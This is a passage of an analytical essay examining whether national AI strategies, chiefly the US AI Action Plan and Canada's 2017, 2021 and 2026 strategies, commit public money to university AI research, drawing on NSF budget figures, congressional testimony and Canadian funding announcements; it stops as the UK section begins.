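# University research funding in national AI strategies, and the case for public investment in it

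## The argument and the terms it uses

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence and how it plans to achieve them. Dozens of governments have published one, usually promising data centres, help for businesses that adopt AI, and training for workers. Critics, many of them university researchers, complain that these strategies often leave out money for university research, which they credit with many of the methods that AI companies now sell. Reading a strategy can show whether it omits this funding, but not whether the omission is a mistake. The government may be neglecting something valuable, or it may have judged correctly that the money already comes from elsewhere or that companies will do the research.

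In May 2025, the Trump administration sent Congress its budget request for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university computer science. The administration named AI one of three "critical activities" and asked for $655.2 million for it, 3.1% more than in 2024, an increase smaller than two years of inflation. It also asked Congress to cut NSF's total budget by 57% and its computing directorate's budget by 65%, from $989.4 million to $346.3 million, as the Congressional Research Service reported in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Two months later, the administration published its national AI strategy, the US AI Action Plan.

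A defender could fairly answer that the proposal did prioritize AI, whose share of NSF's budget would have risen from 7% to 17%. But the AI total was nearly twice the computing directorate's whole proposed budget, so nearly half of it or more would have gone through other parts of NSF. Meanwhile, the general fund for computer science would have shrunk by two thirds. Critics care about that fund because researchers often draw on it before anyone knows that their work will matter to AI.

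### Basic research, applied research and development

Governments classify research spending using definitions from the Frascati Manual, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, reprints them in *Definitions of Research and Development*.

Basic research is work people do to gain knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". In 1977 the US Air Force began paying for a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine an unorthodox theory of how brains learn. Andrew Barto, who joined the project as a junior researcher, describes it as purely curiosity-driven in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM). The project nonetheless grew into reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards.

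Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. BrainGate, a consortium led by researchers at Brown University, built a system that translates brain signals into speech with up to 97% accuracy. In 2023 it let Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, speak to his family again. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, funded the work, according to *A Brief History of U.S. Research Funding* (Bunch, 2025).

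Development uses existing knowledge to make a new or better product or process. An AI company is doing development when its engineers take a published design for a language model and work out how to run it cheaply enough to serve millions of customers.

Much of what governments promise in AI strategies falls outside all of these. In its survey of companies, NCSES does not count software that a firm builds from known methods, or a product that it adapts for one client, unless the work adds significantly to knowledge, which excludes most AI adoption. The White House budget office, whose rules NCSES reprints, tells agencies to record major equipment and research facilities as physical assets, and the training of scientists as education. So a government can spend heavily on data centres, adoption and skills without adding anything to what it records as the conduct of research.

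The line between basic and applied work is less firm than the definitions suggest. France Córdova, a former NSF director, wrote that many university researchers now ignore it. The budget office lets agencies count a study as basic if it is meant to have broad uses, as with research into how plant genomes change, but not if it aims to improve the genome of one crop. By that rule, research into why large AI models perform well on data they were not trained on is basic, even though AI companies would like the answer. Companies may therefore still work on a question in AI even if it is basic.

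### Who pays, and how a grant works

American universities received about $60 billion from the federal government for research of all kinds in 2023, according to Bunch. The money comes from several agencies rather than a single ministry. Most federal research money serves the mission of the agency that spends it, and Congress provides it through nine of its twelve yearly spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Defense Department and NIH together accounted for 77% of all the federal research and development money that the president proposed for 2026, according to the same service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. That figure includes weapons development and company contracts as well as universities, so it is a poor guide to who funds computer science departments. NSF, a small agency by comparison, matters far more to those departments. The Energy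 Department also funds research, much of it related to its own interests in physics, energy and large-scale computing.

Companies add research contracts, gifts and fellowships, charities make grants, and universities contribute money from their endowments and general budgets. Universities spend some of this money competing for federal funding. Greg Hirth, Brown's vice president for research, told Medicine@Brown (2026) that proposals often need pilot data to show that an approach can work, and that the university often helps pay to collect it.

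To seek a federal grant for a university project, a researcher usually writes a proposal setting out a question, a method and a budget, and the university submits it. Agency staff send it for peer review, which NSF calls merit review. Outside specialists in the field judge its scientific merit and, at NSF, its wider benefits. A programme officer recommends which proposals to fund, based on the reviews and the money available. The agency pays the university, which administers the grant, while the researcher directs the work.

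A grant mostly pays for people's time. Barto wrote in Communications of the ACM that the Air Force money paid his salary as a postdoctoral researcher and supported two graduate students, and that the sponsor required only annual reports and a final report in return. NSF later supported the group on similar terms through a division named for electrical, communications and cyber systems, not AI. A policy that protected only budget lines with "AI" in the title would not have covered that NSF funding.

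### From a strategy to a grant

Four kinds of document connect a government's goals to a researcher's salary, and arguments about research funding go wrong when people quote a figure from one as if it came from another. For NSF in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the figures differed widely.

| Document | Who issues it | Effect on spending | NSF, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The government of the day | Usually none by itself | – |
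| Budget request | The president | Asks Congress for money; binds nobody | $3.9 billion |
| Authorisation | Congress, by law | Permits spending up to a limit | $17.8 billion |
| Appropriation | Congress, by law | Provides the money | $8.75 billion |

The request and the authorised amount come from the Congressional Research Service. The enacted amount comes from *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, a comparison by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

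The largest figure in the table, the $17.8 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, is an authorisation. An authorisation gives an agency its powers and often names a sum, but it "does not provide funding for government activities", according to Saturno's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023). Congress then appropriated less than half of the $17.8 billion. It did not closely follow the president's request either. The administration tried again for fiscal 2027, requesting about $4.0 billion. On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). That was well above the request but still 20% below the previous year.

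Even an appropriation does not determine how much money goes to AI. Congress generally votes totals for a few large accounts and only sometimes directs money to a particular field, so the agency's leaders decide how to divide much of it. The president can occasionally intervene too. In 2025 Congress designated $234 million for NSF's major research equipment as emergency spending, and President Trump cancelled it, saying there was no emergency.

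Several steps separate a strategy from a grant. A strategy can still influence the people involved in those steps: the officials who draft the budget request, the members of Congress who read it, and the agency managers who divide up an account. The strength of that influence varies by country. In the United States, Congress overrode the president on the total, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a strategy's omission of funding as a cut.

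### The postwar bargain

The case for public research money is much older than the complaint about AI. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, how the government could support research in peacetime. Bush (1945) replied the following July with *Science—the Endless Frontier*, which argued that basic research provides "scientific capital", the fund of knowledge from which new products and industries draw. He thought universities were the best place for this research because researchers there had the most freedom and the least pressure for quick results. He expected companies to apply new knowledge eagerly but not to produce enough of it, since basic research "is essentially noncommercial in nature".

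Bush also gave estimates of research spending, though he admitted that the definitions behind them were arbitrary. Between 1930 and 1940, annual spending by industry and government grew from $140 million to $309 million, almost all of it for applied work, while spending in colleges and universities grew from $20 million to $31 million. His complaint was that university research was growing more slowly than the applied research that depended on it. He proposed a federal programme that would cost $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million a year after five years.

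He did not estimate the return. He wrote that some fraction of basic research was statistically certain to produce highly useful discoveries. That is probably true, but a programme can produce useful discoveries and still cost more than they are worth.

The arrangement that followed is often called a bargain, in which the government pays, universities control the research, and industry uses what they publish. Congress wrote much of it into law in the *National Science Foundation Act of 1950*, which Truman signed on May 10. The Act directed NSF to support basic research through grants and contracts and to avoid concentrating research in too few places, and it barred NSF from running its own laboratories. NSF was smaller than Bush had wanted. Other agencies had expanded during the five years of delay, so it never became the main funder of basic research. Bush had also wanted an independent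 board to appoint its director, but the president did so instead. In 1968, according to NSF, Congress authorized it to support applied research as well.

The National Science Foundation struggled to get funding from the start. The 1950 Act authorised up to $15 million a year after the first year. Truman asked for $14 million for the year starting in July 1951, the House voted for $300,000, and Congress settled on $3.5 million, as Physics Today reported in *National Science Foundation* (1951).

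Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, apply Bush's case to AI. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computing in North America, and nearly all of them work at universities that would gain from the money. They argue that nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, so the government should support a broad range of basic AI research, including ideas that the market has little reason to fund. This is a good reason to spread money widely but a weaker reason to spend more, since an agency could also get breadth by making smaller grants to more people.

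They also warn that without more work on fundamental questions, progress in AI "will eventually stall". Bush had written that industry "would eventually stagnate" if basic research were long neglected. Neither warning includes a date, so years of fast commercial progress or a single bad budget would not be enough to test it.

### The five premises

Put in order, the modern complaint is an argument with five premises:

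1. Leading national strategies commit little or no new money to university AI research.
2. Public funding for that research is low or falling, by a measure that matters.
3. Earlier public research was a cause of today's commercial AI.
4. Extra public research money returns more than it costs.
5. Companies will not do this research in its place.

The conclusion is that national AI strategies should fund university research.

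Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and readers can check them against the strategies and budgets. Premise 2 also involves a judgement about which measure matters. NSF's appropriation for 2026 was 3% below the previous year's, about half of what Congress had authorised, and more than twice what the president had requested. All three comparisons are accurate, so an advocate can choose whichever one supports their case.

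Premises 3, 4 and 5 are harder to test because they are causal, and each involves a comparison with something nobody observed. Showing that public research caused commercial AI requires some idea of whether companies would have found the same methods without it, and how much later. Measuring the return on extra money requires an estimate of how the researchers who did not get it would have done with it. The claim about companies is a forecast of how they would behave if governments reduced their funding.

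The conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. If premise 1 is false, the critics have misread the strategies and have no grievance against them, though research might still deserve more money. If premise 2 is false, leaving research funding out of a strategy could be harmless, since a government that already funds research well through its ordinary budget doesn't need to announce it again. More money might still be worthwhile, but the case for it would be less urgent.

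The argument depends less on premise 3 than the debate suggests. The history of AI is the most vivid evidence that university research is worth its cost, but economists have studied the returns to research in many other fields, and those studies could support premise 4. Even if premise 3 is true, it does not establish premise 4, because grants in the 1970s and 1980s went to a small field that companies mostly ignored, while new grants will go to a crowded one.

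Only premise 4 is essential to the economic case. If it is false, supporters have to rely on other reasons, such as national security, the training of researchers, or the need for experts who can examine AI systems without working for the companies that sell them.

Premise 5 matters because it affects premise 4. Suppose a government spends $100 on research that is worth $300 to society. If companies would have done none of it, society gains $200. If they would have done 80% of it anyway, the public money adds only $60 of new benefit and looks like a loss. This understates the benefit, because the companies can spend the money they saved on something else, possibly more research. Economists call this displacement of private spending by public spending crowding out. A study that allows for crowding out when it estimates the return has tested both premises together, so subtracting for it again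 would count it twice.

Together, the five premises, if true, support the claim that governments should spend more on university AI research. They do not show that governments should commit the money in their AI strategies, since in the United States, at least, Congress decides the amount in a separate law each year. To support that conclusion, critics also have to show that what a government puts in its strategy changes what its legislature and agencies later spend.

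## What counts as leaving research funding out: the US AI Action Plan

A critic who says that an AI strategy leaves out research funding could mean that the government never mentioned universities, praised them without funding them, funded something else, or promised support and then cut the budget. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since a government may have done only one of these things.

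### Five degrees of omission

| Degree | What the government does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Publishes a strategy that does not mention university research | The text, read for academics and research agencies as well as the word "university" |
| Unfunded mention | Supports university research in the strategy but commits no money to it | Research recommendations with no sums, and no request to the legislature for any |
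| Substitution | Pays for computing, data centres or AI adoption, but not for research | Spending rules that do not let recipients pay researchers |
| Relabelling | Announces money that research agencies already had as if it were new | Accounts in which the total does not rise and the same projects appear under a new name |
| Contradiction | Promises research in the strategy and cuts it in the budget | A strategy and a budget from the same government, covering the same research in the same years |

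A reader can tell from the strategy alone whether it does not mention research funding or mentions it without committing money. Detecting the other three kinds of omission requires budgets and grant records, which governments publish separately and often later.

When a plan offers computing access in place of research funding, the substitution is easy to miss because university researchers do need computing. But a group that receives free supercomputer time still needs money to pay the student who will use it.

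Relabelling looks a lot like moving money between fields. Suppose an agency spends $80 million a year on robotics grants. It could rename them "AI and robotics" and announce $80 million for AI without giving any researcher more money. Or it could take $80 million from chemistry and give it to AI researchers. The agency's total is the same either way, so a critic who wants to prove relabelling has to look at the projects.

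The five ways of leaving research funding out form only a loose scale. Contradiction usually does the most harm, because researchers lose money they were counting on, while silence may do none if the government already pays for the research through its ordinary budget.

### What the plan recommends

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Its main research recommendations are these:

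- Computing: NSF should work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that began in 2024. It should also build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR. Agencies should help create a market in which academics and startups can buy large amounts of computing without signing long contracts.
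- A research plan: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) should publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan.
- AI-enabled science: NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should invest in automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry and biology. The government should also sign long-term agreements with focused research organisations, which are independent teams that each work on one scientific problem.
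- Datasets: agencies should give researchers credit for good public datasets when they judge their next proposals, and make grant holders disclose non-sensitive data that AI models use in their research. NSF and the Energy Department should set up secure computing for work on restricted federal data.
- Research on AI itself: the government should "prioritize investment in theoretical, computational, and experimental research" that could lead to new kinds of AI. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, should run a programme with NSF and NIST on why models produce the outputs they do, how to control them and how to make them robust to attack.
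- Testing: the Energy Department and NSF should invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in realistic settings.

None of these comes with a dollar figure, and neither does anything else in the innovation and infrastructure pillars, including data centres and worker training. The administration listed actions for agencies without giving funding amounts, so it did not single out research by leaving its funding unspecified.

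The plan refers to academic research and academics, but its innovation and infrastructure pillars never use the word "universities". Mark Muro, a contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), noticed its absence from the two sections on science. The administration called open models essential for academic research, proposed a hackathon for "the best and brightest from U.S. academia", and offered NAIRR to researchers and educators across the country. Muro also credited the plan with a nod to basic and applied research.

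The recommendation on research into new kinds of AI is the closest to what the critics want, but it is also among the vaguest. It says only that the government should reflect this priority in the forthcoming strategic plan, without naming an agency, a programme or an amount.

### The strategic plan has not appeared

OSTP had started on that document before the Action Plan came out. On April 29, 2025, it asked the public how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version and received 332 relevant responses, according to *90 FR 17835* (2025), a page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The new version was meant to map out federal AI research over the next three to five years.

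The new strategic plan does not seem to have been finished. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the briefing paper for a January hearing, cited only the request for comments as progress on it. None of the announcements OSTP posted on the White House website between late May and the end of October 2026 is the new plan.

Fifteen months after the Action Plan, there still seemed to be no strategic plan to check for funding. Such a plan might not have included any, since the administration said its purpose was "to guide Federal AI research investments". Agency managers could still have used one to decide which kinds of basic AI research to protect when budgets were tight, and critics could have compared it with the grants that followed. NSF has kept funding AI research through its ordinary programmes, but the delay removes the only means the Action Plan offered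 for carrying out its recommendation on research into new kinds of AI.

### Whether a strategy should contain money

Jarret Cummings quickly raised the complaint about funding in *Trump AI Action Plan*, a commentary for EDUCAUSE, an association that represents technology staff in higher education. He found that the White House had not asked Congress for new money for any of the items that university researchers would care about, including NAIRR, AI-enabled science and testbeds. The plan implied that agencies would pay from their existing budgets, which Cummings thought put the goals in doubt. He made the same objection to a proposal for the Energy Department's laboratories to train more students in AI research.

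The obvious defence of the Action Plan is that a president cannot appropriate money by publishing a strategy. This administration also generally puts its research priorities in separate documents. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), for example, covers AI among many other technologies but leaves research budget priorities for fiscal 2028 to a separate memo. In a similar memo in September 2025, after the Action Plan, the White House told agencies to focus their research money on a handful of areas, with AI and quantum computing at the top, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

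This defence works against a critic who expected to find a sum in the plan. Otherwise it does little for the administration, because it refers the reader to the budget, and the White House had not simply left the funding question for later. Two months before the Action Plan, it had publicly asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half.

Cummings's narrower point also holds. A strategy cannot provide money, but an administration can use one to tell Congress that its goals require some. The administration has asked Congress for other things, in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence it published in March 2026. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) summarises those requests as covering child protection, the local effects of data centres, censorship, AI-ready data, the workforce and a national standard that would override some state laws. The summary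 does not mention research grants.

### The money that followed

NSF announced several awards that matched the plan, so the plan appears to have had some effect on research spending. This complicates the critics' case.

*Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) reported that, within a week of the plan's release, NSF announced $100 million for five AI Research Institutes, including a new one on materials science led by Cornell University. The administration can reasonably cite this as funding for university research, but it is poor evidence that the Action Plan expanded the institutes programme. NSF started the programme in 2020 and already had 29 institutes, each with about $20 million over five years, so five more awards totalling $100 million continued it at its usual size. *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan*, a newsletter item from COSSA, an association of social science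 organisations, described several COSSA member universities as receiving "renewed" NSF funding for AI.

The automated laboratories are a better example for the defence. After the plan recommended them, NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which scientists can operate remotely, according to the House Science Committee. The Wilson Center reported that by August 2026 the network's funding had grown to $400 million, with $380 million from NSF and the rest from philanthropy. NSF's share is larger than the whole budget the administration had proposed for the agency's computing directorate in 2026, although the laboratory money presumably covers several years. NSF may have been planning some of this anyway, but it is still decent evidence that a strategy can influence an agency's spending even when it provides no money itself.

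It is less clear how much of this reaches people who study AI. The laboratories will mainly help chemists, biologists and materials scientists run more experiments. NSF also put $75 million into open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA, but the project's leader is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory rather than a university. NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams by August 2026, mostly by giving them access to resources they could not afford. A computer scientist studying why large models generalise could use the open models and the computing time, but would still need a grant to hire a graduate student.

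This is only partly substitution. The AI institutes and some of the other programmes do pay for research, but the new money is weighted towards equipment and access, roughly as one would expect from the plan's more specific recommendations.

The Wilson Center's audit of the whole plan also found the record strongest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where the recommendation needed appropriations or construction. Research programmes fall into the weaker group because they need appropriations every year. By August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records.

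### Five billion dollars for AI in science

The largest sum came a year after the plan, for the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched this programme in November 2025 with no defined budget. It is led from the Energy Department and combines federal datasets, supercomputers and AI to speed up science. On July 22, 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee that more than fifteen agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

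Kovac (2026) reported from the same hearing, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Kratsios also said there that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. If agencies take the $5 billion out of a shrinking total, it cannot be extra money for science as a whole. In that case, they have either renamed existing projects or moved money from other work.

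Kovac's report does not list the projects, so we can't tell which. The White House said that the money would pay for research awards, funding competitions, datasets and facilities, so university scientists may well receive some of it. But the Genesis Mission is for research that uses AI, in areas such as energy, medicine and materials, and very little of what Kratsios has told Congress about it concerns research into AI itself. Critics therefore have fair grounds to suspect relabelling, although they can't yet prove it.

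### Cutting the agency the plan relies on

Raj Korpan, another contributor to the Brookings collection, most directly accused the administration of contradicting itself, writing that it was "gutting" NSF while relying on the agency to carry out the plan. He said that by late July 2025 the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 active NSF grants on political grounds, in subjects from science education to foundational AI, and was illegally withholding billions of dollars.

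Korpan overstated NSF's role a little. He wrote that the agency was to lead new AI research laboratories, but under the plan, NSF shares the automated laboratories with the Energy Department and NIST, and they are for the natural sciences. He also listed research on interpretable AI among NSF's duties, but the plan puts DARPA in charge of it. His main point holds, because NSF appears in most of the research recommendations. His figure of 1,600 cancelled grants is harder to use, because he did not say how many were for AI, and the mention of science education suggests that many were not.

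Chinasa Okolo, a recent computer science PhD writing in the same collection, focused more on people. She argued that the proposed cuts to NSF worked against the plan's own objectives, because academic research is the foundation of AI and universities train the researchers. She wanted more fellowships and AI institutes. The Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* (2025) criticized the administration for cutting other sciences but found no clear reason for more public spending on AI, since companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on it in 2025.

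Kratsios testified for the administration at a hearing on the Action Plan on January 14, 2026. His written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), named three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. It did not mention funding for university research. During questions, recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), he told the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, that the government had to keep investing in critical AI research. He said AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent while trying to "right size" the budget.

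This is accurate for NSF, where the administration had requested slightly more for AI than in 2024. But it also supports most of Korpan and Okolo's complaint, because if AI was the one area that kept its funding, the others did not, and those include much of the computer science and mathematics that AI researchers draw on. Zhang found that the request would add money for AI to many of NSF's research directorates while cutting the same directorates by 40% to 75%. Proposals with "AI" in the title might have been fine, but work like Andrew Barto's early research on reinforcement learning, which NSF did not fund as AI, would have been competing for the remaining money.

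Kratsios expressed support for public research on AI. When Representative George Whitesides asked about the risk of AI systems improving themselves, Kratsios replied that federal research money could make a big difference and that the government should fund people working on the problem. When Scott Franklin, who sits on the subcommittee that funds the Energy Department, asked which programmes Congress should be sure to sustain, Kratsios chose small nuclear reactors and the Genesis Mission. That answer is weak evidence of his wider priorities, because Franklin had asked mainly about the department's work.

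Kratsios had less to say about what was happening inside NSF. When Representative Suhas Subramanyam told him in January that the agency had lost more than a third of its staff, he defended the general idea of reorganising agencies around the president's goals. In July, members asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending in 2026. Kratsios said he did not know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded, according to Kovac. FedScoop reported that he also said the White House was not involved in choosing which NSF proposals to fund. Members had reason to press him on this because the White House budget office had proposed a rule to let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Kratsios defended the change as a response to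 a decline in original ideas and said NSF would still award grants on merit.

The delays matter to the charge of contradiction because researchers cannot spend an appropriation until the agency awards the grants. Congress had blocked most of the proposed cut for 2026, but if the delays continue, the administration could still achieve part of it without Congress's agreement. The $1 billion covers all of NSF's fields, though, and nobody at the hearing established how much of it was for AI.

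### Which degree the plan shows

The Action Plan recommends academic research on AI several times but gives no sum for it, so judged on its text, it is an unfunded mention. The first premise of the critics' argument is therefore true for the United States, but only in a weak sense, because the plan gives no sums for its other priorities either.

The more serious failing is a contradiction in the administration's policy more than in the plan itself. The White House promised investment in new kinds of AI two months after asking Congress for deep cuts to NSF's computing directorate. Its budget request protected funding labeled as AI but not the wider research that AI depends on. Congress then prevented most of the damage for 2026. The budget request and the delayed grants are much better evidence that the administration neglected university research than anything missing from the plan.

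## Whether other countries' strategies leave it out too

The critics' first premise is about national strategies in general, so one American plan isn't enough to settle it. American plans are also a weaker guide to what researchers will receive, because Congress regularly ignores the president's budget requests. In Canada and the United Kingdom, parliament usually passes the government's budget with few changes, so a sum in a national strategy is a better guide.

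### Research on AI and research that uses AI

Governments use the phrase "AI research" for two kinds of work. Research on AI is work to understand or improve AI itself, such as looking for a cheaper way to train models or studying why they fail on unfamiliar problems. Research that uses AI applies it to a question in another field, as when a chemist uses a model to pick which molecules to test.

When the Canadian government asked for advice on its new AI strategy, the country's research funders submitted a joint response. The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Canada’s AI Strategy Task Force* described "the next phase from research on AI to AI-supported research". The funders asked for more money for both, but put "AI for Science" first among their three themes and predicted that the next breakthrough in any field would increasingly come from applying AI to it.

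Some projects both apply AI and advance it. Google DeepMind had to design new kinds of neural network to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem in biology. Most projects are easier to classify, though, and the difference matters to the critics' argument because their historical evidence concerns research on AI itself, such as the early work on reinforcement learning. Money for AI in drug discovery may be very well spent, but it mostly goes to different people, and a government could cut funding for research on AI itself while truthfully reporting that its spending on "AI research" had gone up.

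### Canada: from chairs to customers

Canada was the first country to launch a national AI strategy, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI and digital innovation needs science too*. That strategy was close to what the critics want. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the first phase, from 2017 to 2022, at C$125 million from the 2017 budget. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research programmes, ran it and used the money to fund research chairs (posts with several years of support) at Canadian universities. CIFAR also brought together three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The government mainly wanted to attract and keep top researchers, and commercial use of their work was secondary.

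The second phase of Canada's strategy, which began in 2021, had more money and different priorities. The government committed C$443.8 million in its 2021 budget and another C$174 million in late 2024, under the heading "Driving AI adoption and use". Commercialisation became the first of three pillars, with talent and research third. CIFAR's share of the 2021 money was C$208 million over ten years, a little under half. A further C$40 million paid for researchers' computing, while the three institutes got C$60 million to help businesses turn research into products.

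CIFAR's C$208 million covers ten years, while the earlier C$125 million covered five, so the average fell from C$25 million a year to about C$21 million, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, because the government may not have spread either sum evenly and some of the 2024 money may have gone to research. Still, Canada's AI budget grew severalfold between the two phases, while the part for academic researchers seems to have stayed about the same or shrunk.

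The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published on June 4 under the name AI for All, takes this further. It contains C$2.3 billion in spending, according to Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*. The main commitments with a bearing on research, and the largest of the others, are these:

- C$700 million to give small and medium-sized companies affordable computing
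- C$500 million for regional programmes that help businesses adopt and commercialise AI
- C$500 million for a fund that invests in growing Canadian AI companies
- C$200 million for a "mission" to improve health with AI
- C$130 million for commercialisation programmes at Amii, Mila and Vector, including support for researchers who start companies
- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly for technical research
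- an increase in CIFAR's AI chairs from 130 to nearly 200, with no sum attached

So the one clear commitment to university research on AI is the only commitment with no stated cost. The number of new posts is also uncertain, because University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* counts 143 existing chairs, which would make the increase closer to 57 than 70.

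McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that the three institutes and the safety institute would receive more than C$200 million between them. Of this, C$130 million is for commercialisation and C$50 million is for the safety institute, which is a government body, so most of the total is not research funding. The rest, more than C$20 million, is presumably for the chairs.

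As a crude estimate, CIFAR's C$208 million over ten years, divided among 130 chairs, comes to C$160,000 per chair per year. At that rate, 70 more would cost about C$11 million a year, or C$56 million over five years. This is probably a bit high, since the C$208 million also paid for training and other programmes, although the government could make the new chairs more generous. As a check, the sums published in the strategy leave less than C$200 million of the C$2.3 billion for everything without a published price, if the C$200 million health mission includes two C$100 million health data projects that the government also announced. On any of these figures, the new chairs are a small part of the strategy, most likely 2% or 3%.

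### Why Canada changed its aims

Canadian ministers decided that research was no longer the country's main problem. The government describes Canada as a world leader in AI research, then lists the benefits it has failed to gain from that position. Only 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and nearly 70% of startups led by Canadians end up with headquarters abroad. The government therefore made 60% business adoption by 2034 its most prominent target, and it has told the AI institutes that they "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies".

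The government shows the same priority when it describes the researchers it already funds. Its examples from the chairs programme are an AI note-taker for emergency doctors, a way of detecting cancer during surgery, and a fact-checking assistant for journalists. It adds that "These are not lab experiments". All three sound useful, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, whom the government credits with founding modern AI in Canada, became famous for a different kind of work.

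This is a more serious challenge to the critics than neglect would be. If Canada pays for the research and American companies collect most of the profit, a Canadian finance minister has good reason to spend any additional money on keeping companies in Canada. This is a weaker argument for holding research spending flat. Canada has strong researchers now because it funded them earlier, and the government itself warns that "every major economy is courting the same researchers".

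Outside the chairs programme, the government promised a public supercomputer that university researchers would share with smaller companies. It also said it would support research on foundation models "built with safety at their core" (foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products), but it gave no amount for this research.

### What Canadian researchers said

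Canadian university leaders were mostly pleased. Robert Asselin, who heads U15 Canada, an association of fifteen research universities, told University Affairs that the strategy "doubles down on what has made Canada an AI leader". U15 Canada (2026) also welcomed the extra chairs. CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, called the announcement "a powerful affirmation" of the importance of research. David Hornsby, a vice-provost at Carleton University, did complain of an omission, but it was the need for human decision-making rather than funding.

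This praise is only modest evidence that the strategy is good for research. CIFAR will run the expanded programme, U15's members will employ many of the new chairs, and ministers consulted Asselin during the drafting. Organisations in that position rarely criticise an announcement on the day it comes out. Universities Canada (2026) was slightly more guarded. It welcomed the investment in chairs but said Canada would need continued investment in research to stay competitive, and it offered universities as hosts for the new computing infrastructure.

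The *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy*, from the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, came closer to the critics' complaint, asking for "targeted investments" and funding calls that draw on those fields. Opposition politicians and independent experts objected more broadly that the strategy was "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The strategy's failure to give a cost for the chairs is a fair example.

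### Canadian money outside the strategy

Most Canadian researchers get their grants from three federal agencies, which cover health, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Together with the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for equipment and facilities, the agencies say they have put more than C$1 billion into AI research over the past decade. That is roughly C$100 million a year, several times what CIFAR received under the national strategy. The total includes much research that uses AI, such as work on drug discovery and climate models, so the amount for research on AI itself must be smaller.

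These agencies received a large funding increase shortly before the new strategy. The government's 2024 budget gave them C$1.8 billion over five years for core research grants, and a further C$825 million for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Computer scientists have to compete with researchers in every other field for this money, but the total is far larger than anything the AI strategy offers universities.

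The government then sought savings in its 2025 budget. Many departments had to cut up to 15% over three years, but the research agencies had to cut only 2%, according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Budget 2025 analysis*. The Federation thinks the 2024 increase remains in place. In University Affairs' *Federal science cuts may have ripple effect on universities*, Asselin said the decision to protect the agencies reassured him. A small cut after a big increase is hard to call a contradiction, especially compared with the cut the White House proposed for NSF.

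Of the five degrees of omission, substitution is the closest to Canada's 2026 strategy, judged by where the new money goes, though none fits neatly. Companies will get C$700 million of computing, and the institutes will get more to commercialise research than the government appears to be spending on new people to do the research. But the government also committed to more university research, so the strategy was neither silent nor merely encouraging.

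### The United Kingdom: a plan first, money later

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on January 13, 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chairs a government research agency, wrote it, and the government replied the same day. The plan has three parts, which cover laying the foundations for AI, adopting it across the country, and developing domestic AI companies.

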